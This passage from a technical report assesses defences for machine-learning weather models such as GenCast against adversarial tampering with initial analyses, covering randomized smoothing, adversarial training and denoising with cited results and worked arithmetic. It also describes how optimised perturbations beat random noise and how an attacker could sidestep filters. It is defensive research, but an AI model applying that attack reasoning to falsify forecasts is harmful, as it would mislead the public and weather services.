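In the Florence test, 10% noise means errors of roughly 2 K in near-surface temperature at every grid point, because that temperature has a global standard deviation of about 20 K. Where σ_b is 1 K, the GenCast attack can create extreme wind with changes of only about 0.04 K. A model that withstands the Florence noise may therefore be just as vulnerable to attack as GenCast, even though the noise is about fifty times larger than the attack's changes.

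When a perturbation is computed to change a forecast, its effects add up across the inputs, while the effects of random noise mostly cancel. If one forecast value responds linearly to 5 million inputs, a perturbation proportional to its sensitivity to each input moves it about 2,236 (√5,000,000) times as far as typical random noise of the same root-mean-square size.

Running more random trials hardly narrows the gap between random and worst-case perturbations. The largest effect is typically about twice the usual size in 30 draws and about five times the usual size in a million. A tester therefore has to compute the worst perturbation instead of relying on random draws to find it.

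Experiments on FourCastNet, the predecessor of FourCastNetv2, illustrate the difference between random noise and optimised perturbations. According to *Forecasting Fails*, the average of its forecasts stays close to the unperturbed forecast when the input contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. But an optimised perturbation made its 24-hour forecast look more like a chosen state from 120 hours ahead than like the actual weather at 24 hours. The comparison is not quite fair, because this attack had no size limit and averaging over many noisy forecasts hides the individual ones that go wrong.

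### How randomized smoothing works

Randomized smoothing makes forecasts from many copies of the analysis, each with its own Gaussian noise added. Unlike noise-augmented training, it comes with a mathematical guarantee that holds for any model and any attack up to a given total size.

The guarantee holds because noisy copies of the true analysis overlap with noisy copies of the altered one. Each set of copies forms a cloud of possible inputs. If the distance between the two clouds is small compared with their width, most points could have come from either. The model's average forecasts over the two clouds then cannot differ much, even if the model is very sensitive to small changes in its input.

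For real-valued forecasts, the median gives a much better guarantee than the average. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) developed median smoothing in *Detection as Regression* for object detectors, which output the coordinates of boxes around objects in a picture. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, R the length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared changes), and Φ(z) the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The attack cannot push the median above the Φ(R/σ) quantile of the forecasts made from noisy copies of the clean analysis, or below the Φ(−R/σ) quantile.

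If R equals σ, for example, these are the 84% and 16% quantiles. If the noisy wind forecasts for a city have a mean and median of 10 m/s, and 84% of them are below 12 m/s, the attacked median cannot exceed 12 m/s. The bound for the average depends instead on the full range of values the model could output. If that range is 0 to 100 m/s, the corresponding formula allows the average to rise to 39 m/s, because a few extreme forecasts could raise it.

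The bound works in both directions, so a defender who sees only the altered analysis can still use it. The median of the noisy forecasts from the clean analysis must lie between the same two quantiles of the noisy forecasts from the altered one. This guarantee limits how far tampering can shift the median, but it doesn't limit the model's ordinary error.

The noise must be white after the defender divides each variable by its noise level. Spatially correlated noise also gives a guarantee, but R must then be measured relative to the noise's correlations. Fine-grained perturbations are very large by that measure, so the bound is weak for them.

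### What the bound is worth for a weather model

Neither Chiang and colleagues nor Imgrund and colleagues calculated this bound for a weather model, but their figures can be combined with simple arithmetic. A state of 5 million values, each changed by ε on average, gives R = ε√5,000,000. The table sets the noise σ equal to σ_b and uses both readings of the GenCast budget.

| Perturbation | R for one altered state | R for two altered states | Upper limit on the median, one state |
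|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08%, literal reading | 1.8σ_b | 2.5σ_b | 96.4% quantile |
| 0.25%, literal reading | 5.6σ_b | 7.9σ_b | 99.999999% quantile |
| 0.08%, total-noise reading | 89σ_b | 126σ_b | None in practice |
| 0.25%, total-noise reading | 159σ_b | 225σ_b | None in practice |

The first row gives a usable guarantee. With 1,000 noisy forecasts, the clean median would lie roughly between the 36th lowest and the 36th highest, apart from sampling error. The defender could use fewer runs, since the highest of 82 forecasts exceeds the 96.4% quantile with 95% confidence. When both input states are altered, as in the real attack, such a bound takes more than 500 forecasts.

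The guarantee is useless in the other rows. Even on the literal reading, estimating the limiting quantile at the full budget would require hundreds of millions of forecasts. On the total-noise reading, which is very probably the right one, no feasible number would be enough. To bring R/σ back to 1.8 at 89σ_b, the defender would have to add noise of 50σ_b. Where σ_b is 1 K, that means random temperature errors of 50 K at every point, which would obscure most of the weather information in the initial conditions.

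The difficulty comes from the size of the input. If an attacker may change every value by a fixed small amount, the total length of the change grows with the number of values, while the noise level stays the same. The guarantee for object detectors from Chiang and colleagues avoids this by limiting the total length to R = 0.36, with σ = 0.25. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading that length evenly over a 640 by 480 pixel colour image changes each value by about 0.0004, a tenth of one step on the usual 256-step scale.

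Smoothing might still work without a useful bound. When Chiang and colleagues attacked their smoothed detector with perturbations within the permitted length, its recall, the share of real objects it found, fell by only 1.1%, far less than the bound allowed. But smoothing helps only if the model's response changes direction within the range of the noise. It averages out a jagged response but leaves a steady slope unchanged, so a model with a linear response would gain nothing. Whether smoothing would help GenCast therefore depends on how jagged its response is at the scale of σ_b, which would be worth measuring.

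Taking the median of a GenCast ensemble is not a substitute for averaging forecasts over noisy inputs. The ensemble members all start from the same altered analysis, so the guarantee does not apply, and the attack succeeded against the median of five members.

### Results from other forecasting models

The closest direct evidence comes from Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*. They attacked DeepVAR, a neural network that forecasts ten related series together, such as the electricity use of ten customers. To alter the forecast for a target series, the attacker could change only the histories of the other series. This resembles a weather attack that changes distant observations to alter the forecast for one city.

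Liu and colleagues multiplied each past value by one plus a random number. They compared an undefended model, a noise-trained model, and a noise-trained model with smoothing. The scores below are weighted quantile losses, which measure the error of a probabilistic forecast, and lower is better. The attack used a fixed perturbation in the traffic rows and drew one from a learned distribution in the electricity rows.

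| Data and number of series the attack could alter | No defence | Noise training | Noise training and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, no attack | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 |
| Traffic, 5 | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.265 |
| Traffic, 9 | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 |
| Electricity, no attack | 0.291 | 0.237 | 0.224 |
| Electricity, 1 | 0.436 | 0.592 | 0.594 |
| Electricity, 3 | 0.725 | 0.574 | 0.458 |
| Electricity, 9 | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 |

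Noise training improved accuracy by 31% on the traffic data and 18% on the electricity data when there was no attack. Its protection against attacks was inconsistent. Almost none of the advantage remained when the attack altered five traffic series, and the noise-trained models did worse than the undefended one when the attack altered one electricity series. Smoothing added little to noise training in most cases and sometimes made results worse. Liu and colleagues do not say in the main text whether they recomputed the attack for each defended model. If they did not, these figures may overstate how well the defences work.

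Their paper also proves a guarantee for smoothed forecasts of several series, but it is looser than the median bound. It limits the change in the forecast's cumulative probabilities to √d R/σ, where d is the number of series. Probabilities cannot change by more than 1 anyway, so with ten series the guarantee adds no constraint once R exceeds about a third of σ.

Other studies are more favourable. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, combined smoothing with noise training for single series and reported better forecasts under attack. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026), which covers models that predict the paths of moving objects, reports consistently smaller errors under attack and at most a marginal loss of accuracy on clean data, although the best way to smooth depended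 on the model.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work for weather models, because they come from forecasts with few inputs. Ten series with 24 past values each make 240 inputs, so a computed perturbation has at most √240, or about 15, times the effect of random noise of the same size. Training with noise somewhat larger than the attack can make up for much of that difference, but not for the factor of 2,000 or 3,000 that is possible with a weather model.

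### What noise costs in forecast skill

The effect on accuracy varies widely between applications. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, noise improved ordinary accuracy, probably because it kept a flexible model from overfitting a limited data set. In object detection, Chiang and colleagues found that smoothing lowered one detector's average precision on unaltered pictures from 48.66% to 31.93%, and they could guarantee only 4.21% under attack. They had not retrained the detector on noisy pictures, and without a separate denoiser in front of it, its score on unaltered pictures fell below 10%. A weather service should likewise expect to lose skill if it smooths a model that was not trained on noise of that size.

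It is still unclear what weather models lose when they are trained with noise. Lizerbram and colleagues did not retrain their model, and Lehmann and colleagues, who trained small versions of Aurora, did not report training any on noisy inputs. The models that removed noise best also lacked fine detail. By the end of two-year rollouts, Aurora and SFNO had only 10 to 20% of ERA5's small-scale energy in upper-level wind and mid-level humidity. This is a warning sign, because a filter that removes fine-grained noise can easily remove fine-grained weather too. It does not prove that tolerance of noise causes blurring, and most of the blurring was already present after one step.

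Smoothing can also remove a severe storm from the forecast, which average scores may not reveal. Suppose every noisy forecast contains the storm, but its position varies so much that no single place is hit in more than 40% of them. The median at each grid point then shows no storm anywhere. The defender can avoid this by first computing a quantity for the whole threatened region in each forecast, such as the highest wind speed, and then taking the median of that quantity across forecasts. The guarantee applies to this median in the same way.

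Of the method's drawbacks, computing time is the easiest to predict. Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 noisy copies of each picture. At ten minutes per forecast, 2,000 weather forecasts would occupy one machine for about two weeks, so the service would need to run many machines in parallel. An ensemble of 50 noisy forecasts takes far less computing time and can show how the model responds to ordinary uncertainty. However, on the likely reading of the GenCast budget, neither 50 nor 2,000 forecasts would guarantee any protection against that attack.

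## Adversarial training

Training with random noise rarely exposes a model to the patterns an attacker would choose. Adversarial training computes those patterns and trains the model on them. It is a standard way to harden image classifiers, but no adversarially trained global weather model appears to have been published by late 2026. A limited search found only further attacks, such as *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025), which controls the size of its changes separately at different scales of space and time. The measured evidence comes from wind-power forecasting and from networks that solve simpler physical equations, while the evidence for weather models consists only of calculations.

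### How the method works

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) gave the method its usual form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a study of image classifiers. Let θ be the model's weights, x a past analysis, y the analysis that followed, L the forecast error and S the set of perturbations within the budget. The developer looks for the weights that

minimise, on average over the training data, the maximum over δ in S of L( f_θ(x + δ), y )

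The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the developer's. Training alternates between them:

1. Take a past analysis and hold the weights fixed.
2. Start from a zero or small random δ and compute, with one backward pass, how the error depends on each value of δ.
3. Move δ a short way in the direction that increases the error, then shrink it if it exceeds the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have run K times.
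5. Update the weights to reduce the error on x + δ, and go on to the next analysis.

The developer has to keep computing new perturbations, because one that hurt the old weights may do little to the new ones.

### Choosing the attack to train against

The budget should match the attack the defender expects. The GenCast attack limits the standard deviation of the change to each variable. A training attack can do the same by subtracting the mean of δ for each variable and rescaling the result. A cap on the change at every point, called an L∞ limit, is simpler, but it excludes attacks that make larger changes in a smaller area. *Forecasting Fails*, for example, includes an attack that alters only values over South America.

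Each variable also needs its own scale. Developers usually divide each variable by its climatological standard deviation, but a single budget of 0.07 in those units would allow near-surface temperature to change by about 1.4 K, whereas 0.07σ_b is only 0.07 K where σ_b is 1 K. Training with the larger budget would teach the model to resist changes large enough to affect the real weather.

If the attack uses too few steps, it stops before finding the worst perturbation, and the model trains against a weaker attacker than the real one. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) trained wind-power models using 100 attack steps. Doubling that number did not make the attack more successful.

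The lead time matters because small faults compound. If a model amplifies a pattern 20% too much at each step, the pattern is about twice as large as it should be after four steps, the length of the GenCast attack. Attacking a single step takes less compute but may miss such faults.

The training attack also needs to target local errors. An attack that adds 30 m/s to the forecast wind at four of GenCast's 65,160 grid points raises the global mean squared error by about 0.06 m²/s², just over 1% of the total if the usual error is 2 m/s. An attack that maximises global error would therefore use its perturbation budget elsewhere, and the model might never train on the perturbation that puts a hurricane over one city. Choosing a new target region and variable at random for each training attack would address this.

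### What the model should learn to predict

The training objective compares the forecast from the altered analysis with y, the weather that followed the unaltered one. This target is correct if somebody has tampered with the analysis. But if x + δ is an accurate analysis of a slightly different day, the correct target is M(x + δ), the atmosphere's response. The input alone does not distinguish the two cases, so a model trained towards y learns to respond less to δ than the atmosphere does.

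Like training with random noise, adversarial training reduces forecast skill when δ resembles the first signs of a real storm. Searching for the worst δ makes such cases more likely, because a change that would alter how the real atmosphere evolves also moves the forecast away from y. The search therefore finds genuine atmospheric sensitivities as well as faults in the model.

Sun (2025) demonstrates the effect in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*. A neural operator, such as FourCastNet, is a network that learns to solve a physical equation, for instance by turning an initial state into a later one. For simple equations, a conventional numerical solver can compute the correct output for any altered input, but nobody can do this exactly for the atmosphere.

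Sun attacked a network trained on Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, in two ways. The fixed-target attack maximised the distance between the network's output and the original solution, while the other attack recomputed the correct solution for the altered input at every step. Sun then measured the network's error against the correct solution for the altered input. As the perturbation budget rose from 0.125 to 1, this error rose from 0.131 to 0.726 under the attack with recomputed solutions but fell slightly, from 0.102 to 0.091, under the fixed-target attack. The fixed-target attack had apparently used its larger budget on changes that also altered the true solution. Training on such perturbations risks suppressing the model's correct responses.

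### Keeping the budget very small

If the perturbation budget is small enough, the original outcome is still a nearly correct training target. In the GenCast study, σ_b is the typical error of a 12-hour GenCast forecast. Suppose the real atmosphere doubles a perturbation of 0.07σ_b every 12 hours. After 12 hours, the true outcome has moved by 0.14σ_b, and training towards the original outcome adds only about 2% to the model's usual squared error. After two days, the true outcome has moved by 1.1σ_b, and the original outcome is clearly the wrong target. Small budgets therefore work best with short lead times, but short lead times miss compounding faults.

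Heinrich and colleagues chose their budget by this kind of reasoning. They let the attacker change wind speeds by at most about 0.5 m/s, because on the power curve of a common turbine this should never alter the true output by more than 10% of its maximum, so they could keep the original outcome as the target. They trained two types of network only on perturbed inputs. A convolutional network (CNN) predicted Germany's total wind power from maps of forecast wind speed, and a recurrent network (LSTM) predicted a single wind farm's output from its recent output and a short series of forecast wind speeds.

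| Network and test | Error after ordinary training | Error after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (CNN), no attack | 5.24% | 6.22% |
| Germany (CNN), attacked | 46.18% | 7.77% |
| Single farm (LSTM), no attack | 12.90% | 13.24% |
| Single farm (LSTM), attacked | 15.30% | 14.99% |

Errors are RMSE as a percentage of installed capacity. The attack raised the CNN's error far more than any change in the true output could account for, so most of the increase came from a fault in the network. Adversarial training removed nearly all of that increase, but it raised the CNN's error on unaltered data by 19%. The LSTM was hardly vulnerable to begin with and gained little from the training.

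This is the most encouraging result for weather models, because the CNN also takes weather maps as input. But it uses only 42,500 wind values for each hour it predicts, whereas GenCast's two input states contain about ten million values. The advantage of computed changes over random ones can therefore be about 15 times larger for GenCast.

Heinrich and colleagues trained the CNN only against attacks that maximise error, but it also resisted attacks aimed at a particular forecast, though some of these still succeeded. A weather model might generalise less well, because the CNN predicts only one number per hour. Almost any attack that makes it badly wrong also pushes that number in a direction useful to a targeted attacker, while a global forecast can go wrong in millions of places. The test attacks had the same perturbation budget and number of steps as the training attacks, so the results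 do not show how the CNN would perform against stronger attacks.

### Taking the target from a physics model

Sun's remedy is to run the solver on each altered input and train the network to match the solver's output. The table shows how much an attack increased the loss after different kinds of training, so smaller increases are better.

| Training | Burgers' equation | Darcy flow (millionths) |
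|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0092 | 9.7 |
| On attacks with a fixed target | 0.0056 | 3.6 |
| On attacks with recomputed solutions | 0.0031 | 1.7 |
| On random changes, original solution as target | 0.0428 | 3.7 |
| On random changes, recomputed solution as target | 0.0080 | 4.8 |

Training on attacked inputs with recomputed solutions gave the best protection on both Burgers' equation and Darcy flow, which describes water seeping through porous ground. The two rows with random changes show the effect of the target solution, because they differ only in that. On Burgers' equation, training towards the original solution left the network nearly five times as vulnerable as ordinary training did. On Darcy flow, the original solution was a slightly better target than the recomputed one, so the harm depends on the equation.

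Training on recomputed attacks did not give the lowest error on ordinary Darcy data, and Sun reports that it can reduce accuracy on such data while improving it on unfamiliar inputs. For the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid motion and underlie physics-based weather models, time and memory limited the training to six rounds in two dimensions. Accuracy improved on 1,015 of 1,442 test data sets.

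A weather service could use its physics-based model, M̂, in the same way. That model has errors of its own, and training directly towards its forecasts would pass them on. One way to reduce this problem is to add only the physics model's response to the perturbation:

target = y + [ M̂(x + δ) − M̂(x) ]

Errors that M̂ makes in both runs cancel. Correcting 10,000 altered analyses at a lead time of 12 hours would take 20,000 short runs, or about 27 years of simulated weather. That is a large but not unreasonable amount of computation for an organisation that produces reanalyses spanning decades. Nobody seems to have tried this correction. The physics model might respond to an unbalanced perturbation with brief, spurious waves, which the learned model would then learn to reproduce.

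This approach needs only forward runs of the physics model. Sun's strongest attacks also used the solver's derivatives, which help the search avoid changes that the solver and the network amplify similarly. Without these derivatives, the search usually found weaker attacks.

### Penalising only the excess sensitivity

A developer could instead penalise the model whenever its forecast changes, but this would suppress real sensitivity along with false. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *StablePDENet* by using the equation itself. For any answer from the network, they calculate the residual r, the amount by which the answer fails to satisfy the equation. Besides training on attacked inputs, they penalise

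‖r(x + δ) − r(x)‖² / ‖δ‖²

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the true solution changes sharply and the network follows it, the residual hardly changes and the penalty stays small. If the network changes in a way that the equation does not allow, the residual grows. For linear equations that are not themselves too sensitive, they prove that limiting the change in the residual also limits the change in the network's error.

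The tested networks solve the one-dimensional heat and Poisson equations. The attack could change each scaled input value by up to 0.05.

| Relative error | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | With the added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, no attack | 1.2% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Heat, attacked | 54% | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| Poisson, no attack | 6.6% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Poisson, attacked | 791% | 4.1% | 2.6% |

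Adversarial training gave most of the benefit, and the penalty roughly halved the remaining error on the heat equation under attack. Without an attack, accuracy fell for one equation and rose for the other. However, Huang and colleagues computed the perturbations against the ordinary network and applied the same ones to all three networks. An attacker who targeted the hardened networks directly would probably cause larger errors than those reported.

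The residual is hard to calculate for a weather model. Successive states are six or twelve hours apart, too far to work out how quickly the weather is changing at a given moment, and the model does not output every quantity that the equations contain. A simpler penalty would set a ceiling on growth:

max( 0, ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖δ‖ − g )²

Here g is the fastest growth that a physics-based model shows for any perturbation over the same period. The penalty applies only to growth above g. The value of g has to come from the fastest-growing patterns, because a limit based on random ones would penalize realistic growth. This version is also untested, and it would limit only the size of a model's response, which could still be in the wrong direction.

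### What it costs to compute

Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the model, which takes about as much computation as one ordinary weight update. Training with K attack steps before each update therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. Madry and colleagues used K = 7 for small colour photographs. With that setting, a model that normally trains for a month would need about eight months.

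Attacks on longer forecasts take more computation. GenCast normally trains on one denoising step at a time, but the attack by Imgrund and colleagues covers four forecast steps and approximates each with two denoising steps, so each gradient takes eight passes through the network.

| Training scheme for a model like GenCast | Cost relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|
| One attack step on one denoising step | 2 |
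| Seven attack steps on one denoising step | 8 |
| Seven attack steps through a two-day forecast | 57 |
| The full 50-step attack through a two-day forecast | 401 |

These figures exclude the memory needed to differentiate through a long forecast and are based on a weight update that still uses a single denoising step.

The most practical way to save compute is to start adversarial training from a finished model. If only the last 5% of updates use seven-step attacks on a single denoising step, total training compute rises by about 35%, compared with 700% if every update uses them. Sun started from trained networks, and Huang and colleagues trained normally for the first 5,000 of 50,000 updates.

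Developers can also reuse perturbations. Huang and colleagues typically computed a batch of attacks with 40 steps and then trained on it for 1,000 updates, so the attack added an average of only 0.04 passes per update. But the perturbations become outdated as the weights change, and the model trains on few different examples. With their batch size of 100, the whole training run used only about 4,500 attacked inputs, which may be enough for a one-dimensional equation but seems far too few for the global atmosphere.

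Research on image classifiers offers two more shortcuts. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019) use each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, and repeat this several times on the same batch. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, use a single attack step from a random start. They also report that a network trained this way can suddenly lose all resistance to multi-step attacks while learning to resist the single-step one. Anyone who trains a weather model this way should therefore test it regularly against a multi-step attack.

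### Whether a weather service should use it

Imgrund and colleagues expect adversarial training to require a prohibitive amount of computation for weather models or to reduce their skill, and they leave closer study to meteorologists. As a more practical step, they recommend that developers routinely test their models against attacks like theirs. They argue that greater robustness, even if incomplete, would force attackers to make larger changes, which are easier to detect.

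The arithmetic of their idealised detection test supports them. The test catches only about 3% of the wind attacks, but its signal grows with the square of the perturbation's size. If a hardened model forced the attacker to double the perturbation, the shift in the test statistic would grow from about 2.5 to about ten standard deviations, and the test would catch nearly all of these attacks. A real detector would gain less, but adversarial training could still be worthwhile without making the model fully robust.

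The summary of the Eviden white paper lists training with adversarial examples among the ways to make a model more resilient, but in the detailed discussion Mahendran and colleagues advise it only against specific weaknesses, where small perturbations produce very different forecasts when they should not. They reason that small differences often do decide whether extreme weather develops, so indiscriminate training could make forecasts less accurate and less confident. To follow this advice, a developer has to know which responses are false, which again requires a comparison with a physics-based model.

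Neither group measured the drawbacks it warns about. Computing time is a strong objection to using long attacks during full training, but a much weaker one to using short attacks during fine-tuning. The possible loss of skill is more serious. A weather model whose error grew by 19%, as the German wind-power network's did, would probably lose its advantage over physics-based forecasts. But the GenCast perturbation budget is so small that defending against it might reduce skill much less.

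Fine-tuning the one-degree version of GenCast against the published attack would be a good first test. Imgrund and colleagues ran all their experiments on one server with four GPUs.

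## Cleaning the analysis before the forecast: denoising and projection

A defender who cannot retrain the forecast model can clean the analysis before the model uses it, removing whatever does not look like weather. A cleaner works with any model, and a weather service can replace it without changing the model's weights. Aurora and SFNO already do something similar internally when they remove random noise from their input. However, cleaners have been tested against attacks on image classifiers, while research on weather data has measured accuracy without an attacker. Any estimate of how well a cleaner would protect a weather model therefore still relies on calculation.

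### Filtering out small scales

The simplest cleaner is a filter that removes fine detail. It splits each weather field into waves of different lengths, multiplies long waves by a factor near one and short waves by a factor near zero, and adds the waves back together. A Gaussian filter of width w multiplies a wave of length L by exp(−2π²w²/L²). With w = 50 km, a 100 km wave keeps less than 1% of its amplitude and a 1,000 km wave keeps 95%.

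The argument for filtering comes from research on image classifiers. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *MANI-Pure* that common attacks mostly change the short wavelengths, which carry an image's fine texture. If a weather attack did the same, filtering would work well. On a quarter-degree grid near the equator, the 50 km filter would shrink a perturbation that varies independently between grid points to about 16% of its original size.

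The same filter would leave 99% of a smooth bump 500 km wide, so an attacker who knows about the filter can confine the search to broad patterns. The FABLE attack already controls its changes separately at different scales. Anyone with the published code can easily check how much the GenCast attack relies on fine patterns by computing the spectrum of its perturbations.

Filtering also weakens real storms. If the pressure dip at the centre of a cyclone has a Gaussian shape of width s, the filter leaves s²/(s² + w²) of its depth. With the 50 km filter, a 60 hPa dip with s = 100 km loses 12 hPa, and a dip with s = 50 km loses half its depth.

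### Encoding and decoding

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a weather state into a much shorter list of numbers, called the latent vector, and the decoder expands that list back into a full state. Developers train the pair on past analyses until the output closely matches the input. Because the latent vector is short, the decoder can produce only a limited range of states, called the learned climatological manifold. To clean an analysis, the defender encodes and decodes it, which removes any part the decoder cannot produce, and then starts the forecast from the result.

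*LaDCast* (Zhuang and Duraisamy, 2025) trained an autoencoder of this kind on ERA5 for 1979–2017. It compresses 84 fields on a 1.5-degree grid, about 2.4 million values, into 37,800 numbers, a factor of 64. If encoding and decoding acted like a simple projection, a perturbation in a random direction would keep about √(1/64), or one eighth, of its length. But an attacker who searches over the 37,800 latent numbers, instead of choosing a random direction, finds changes that the decoder can produce in full.

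Even accidental faults can survive cleaning. ERA5 contains artefacts, including some high in the atmosphere, at 50 hPa. *Neural Compression of Atmospheric States* (2024) reports that one compression model's errors in temperature, wind and humidity jumped at that level in December 2020, which suggests that the model could not reproduce the artefacts. Another model in the study reproduced a humidity artefact near Chile well, so if used for cleaning, it would have passed the fault on to the forecast. The first model's jump in error is more useful as a warning of a fault than as proof that the model removed it, because the output may be wrong in a new way.

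### Adding noise and removing it again

Diffusion purification began with image classifiers. Nie and colleagues introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, in 2022. It relies on a diffusion model, the same type of generative network as GenCast. For a weather analysis, the procedure would be:

1. Divide each variable by its normal scale and add Gaussian noise of a chosen strength.
2. Give the noisy state to a diffusion model trained on past weather, starting at the step that corresponds to that strength.
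3. Let the model remove the noise step by step, then forecast from the result.

The added noise masks the perturbation, and the model replaces the masked detail with detail typical of its training data. Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked inputs become harder to tell apart as the noise grows. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that this does not guarantee that the model will recover the original picture. With too much noise, it can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog.

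Purification could similarly change a storm's strength or position. The proof also offers little help at the scale of a weather model, for the same reason as the randomized smoothing guarantee. The noise at each point would have to be comparable to the perturbation's total length, which is about 159σ_b for one altered state at the full GenCast budget. At tolerable noise levels, purification has to rely on the diffusion model to discount patterns that rarely occur in real weather.

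This often works for images. Huang, Wu and colleagues tested several purifiers in front of the same classifier, using 512 small pictures from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 larger ones from ImageNet. The table shows the percentage the classifier labelled correctly, with and without an attack by AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks.

| Purifier | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, attacked |
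|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 0.0 | 74.9 | 0.1 |
| DiffPure | 86.5 | 85.4 | 71.1 | 42.9 |
| MANI-Pure | 94.1 | 92.2 | 73.1 | 68.9 |

MANI-Pure adds more noise to the frequency bands where the image has little energy and leaves the amplitude of the long waves unchanged. This suits defending against attacks on fine texture. In a weather analysis, it would also preserve much of any change an attacker made to the large-scale flow.

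These percentages depend heavily on how the testers ran the attack. Nguyen and colleagues claim a record for ImageNet with only 44.2% under AutoAttack at the same nominal perturbation size. Differences in the classifiers and in how well the attacks worked through the purifier may each explain part of the gap. The table is therefore evidence that purification can help, but it does not reliably measure how much.

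Computing time matters less when purifying weather analyses than when purifying images. On one H100 GPU, DiffPure takes about four seconds per ImageNet picture and a slower successor takes 47, which is too long for many uses. A weather service needs only a few purified analyses a day. GenCast runs a complete denoising process for every 12 hours of forecast, so a purifier of similar size and step count would take about as much computation as one extra forecast step. GenCast would be a poor purifier, because its denoiser relies on the two latest states, which the attacker may have altered.

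### What a cleaner removes and what it adds

Every cleaner introduces errors of its own, and the perturbation is so small that these can easily outweigh it. Take the temperature at one grid point where σ_b is 1 K. The attacker changes it by δ = 0.07 K. The cleaner keeps a fraction k of that change and adds an unrelated reconstruction error with standard deviation r. Leaving aside the natural error of the analysis, the mean squared error goes from

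δ² to k²δ² + r²

so cleaning makes the temperature more accurate only if r < δ√(1 − k²). For a cleaner that removes four fifths of the perturbation, r has to be below 0.069 K. With r = 0.6 K, the cleaner removes about 0.005 K² of squared error and adds 0.36 K², more than 70 times as much.

The comparison is very different for the forecast that the attacker is trying to alter. If GenCast responds linearly, the full-budget attack moves the wind forecast by 30.7 m/s, while random errors of size σ_b move it by only about 0.14 m/s. A cleaner that removed four fifths of the perturbation would cut the false wind to about 6 m/s, and random reconstruction errors of 0.6σ_b would add about 0.08 m/s. The damage comes from the perturbation's pattern, so a cleaner that breaks up the pattern can be worth having even if it makes nearly every value in the analysis slightly less accurate.

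Autoencoders blur sharp features such as storms and fronts, where forecasts are most sensitive, so their reconstruction errors are not random. The cleaner also adds its error to every forecast, whether or not there is an attack. If the natural error were 1 K, an independent 0.6 K error from the cleaner would raise the total to about 1.17 K every day.

### Published reconstruction errors

The value of 0.6 K is realistic. Zhuang and Duraisamy give errors for their own autoencoder, DC-AE, and for an older one, VAEformer, which compresses less and uses a similar grid. Both sets are for 2018, a year outside DC-AE's training data. The last column shows the smaller error divided by 0.071, which is the background error at which the GenCast budget would equal the reconstruction error.

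| Variable | VAEformer, compressed 16 times | DC-AE, compressed 64 times | Background error needed for the attack to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature at 850 hPa | 0.58 K | 0.65 K | 8.2 K |
| Temperature near the surface | 0.74 K | 0.78 K | 10.4 K |
| East–west wind at 10 m | 0.49 m/s | 0.55 m/s | 6.9 m/s |
| North–south wind at 10 m | 0.45 m/s | 0.54 m/s | 6.3 m/s |
| Sea-level pressure | 0.28 hPa | 0.30 hPa | 3.9 hPa |

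A modern 12-hour forecast has much smaller errors than those in the last column. With σ_b at 1 K, the attack changes temperatures by about a tenth of these autoencoders' own error. Under the literal reading of the GenCast budget, the ratio is closer to 1 in 250.

Stronger compression does not appear to help. *Appa* (2025), an assimilation system built on a diffusion model, compresses weather states by a factor of 450. About half of its reconstruction errors are below 0.10 in standardised units, with somewhat higher errors for wind and humidity. These errors are large compared with a perturbation of a few hundredths of σ_b. Autoencoders also become less accurate over time, and DC-AE's error for sea-level pressure grew by 10% between 2018 and 2022.

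The information lost in cleaning may matter less at longer lead times. LaDCast, the forecast model that Zhuang and Duraisamy built on DC-AE, works entirely with latent vectors, so every forecast starts from a compressed analysis. They call compression a main source of its error, yet report skill close to that of ECMWF's ensemble. This suggests training or fine-tuning the forecast model on cleaned analyses, so that it learns to forecast without the information the cleaner removes.

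### What happens to cyclone cores

Average reconstruction errors are a poor measure of how well compression preserves severe storms, because a cyclone's core covers only a handful of grid points. On a 1.5-degree grid, neighbouring points near the equator are about 167 km apart, which is more than the width of many hurricane cores. LaDCast predicted the tracks of three past storms well, including Hurricane Dorian. But large-scale winds steer a cyclone, so a good track does not show that compression preserved the core's strength.

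The available evidence suggests that passing weather data through an autoencoder removes fine detail. Melinc, Perkan and Zaplotnik (2025), in *A unified neural background-error covariance model*, passed 50 equally plausible short forecasts from ECMWF through their autoencoder. The differences between the forecasts survived reasonably well for the height of pressure surfaces, which varies smoothly, but poorly for wind and humidity, and most of the fine detail that distinguishes one forecast from another was lost.

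Diffusion models can produce sharp detail, so a purifier based on one need not blur a storm. But it might weaken a record-breaking cyclone, because purification moves a state towards those that are common in the training data, and such cyclones are rare. This weakening would help an attacker who wanted to hide the storm.

A weather service can measure how much a cleaner alters cyclone cores before adopting it, by running the analyses of several hundred past cyclones through it and comparing the lowest pressure and highest wind before and after. Exempting the area around a known storm from cleaning would preserve the core, but it would also leave the analysis unprotected where an attacker's changes matter most.

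### Data assimilation as a cleaner

Data assimilation already does something similar to purification. Roughly speaking, a purifier looks for the state x that gives the smallest value of

‖x − x̃‖² / σ² − 2 log p(x)

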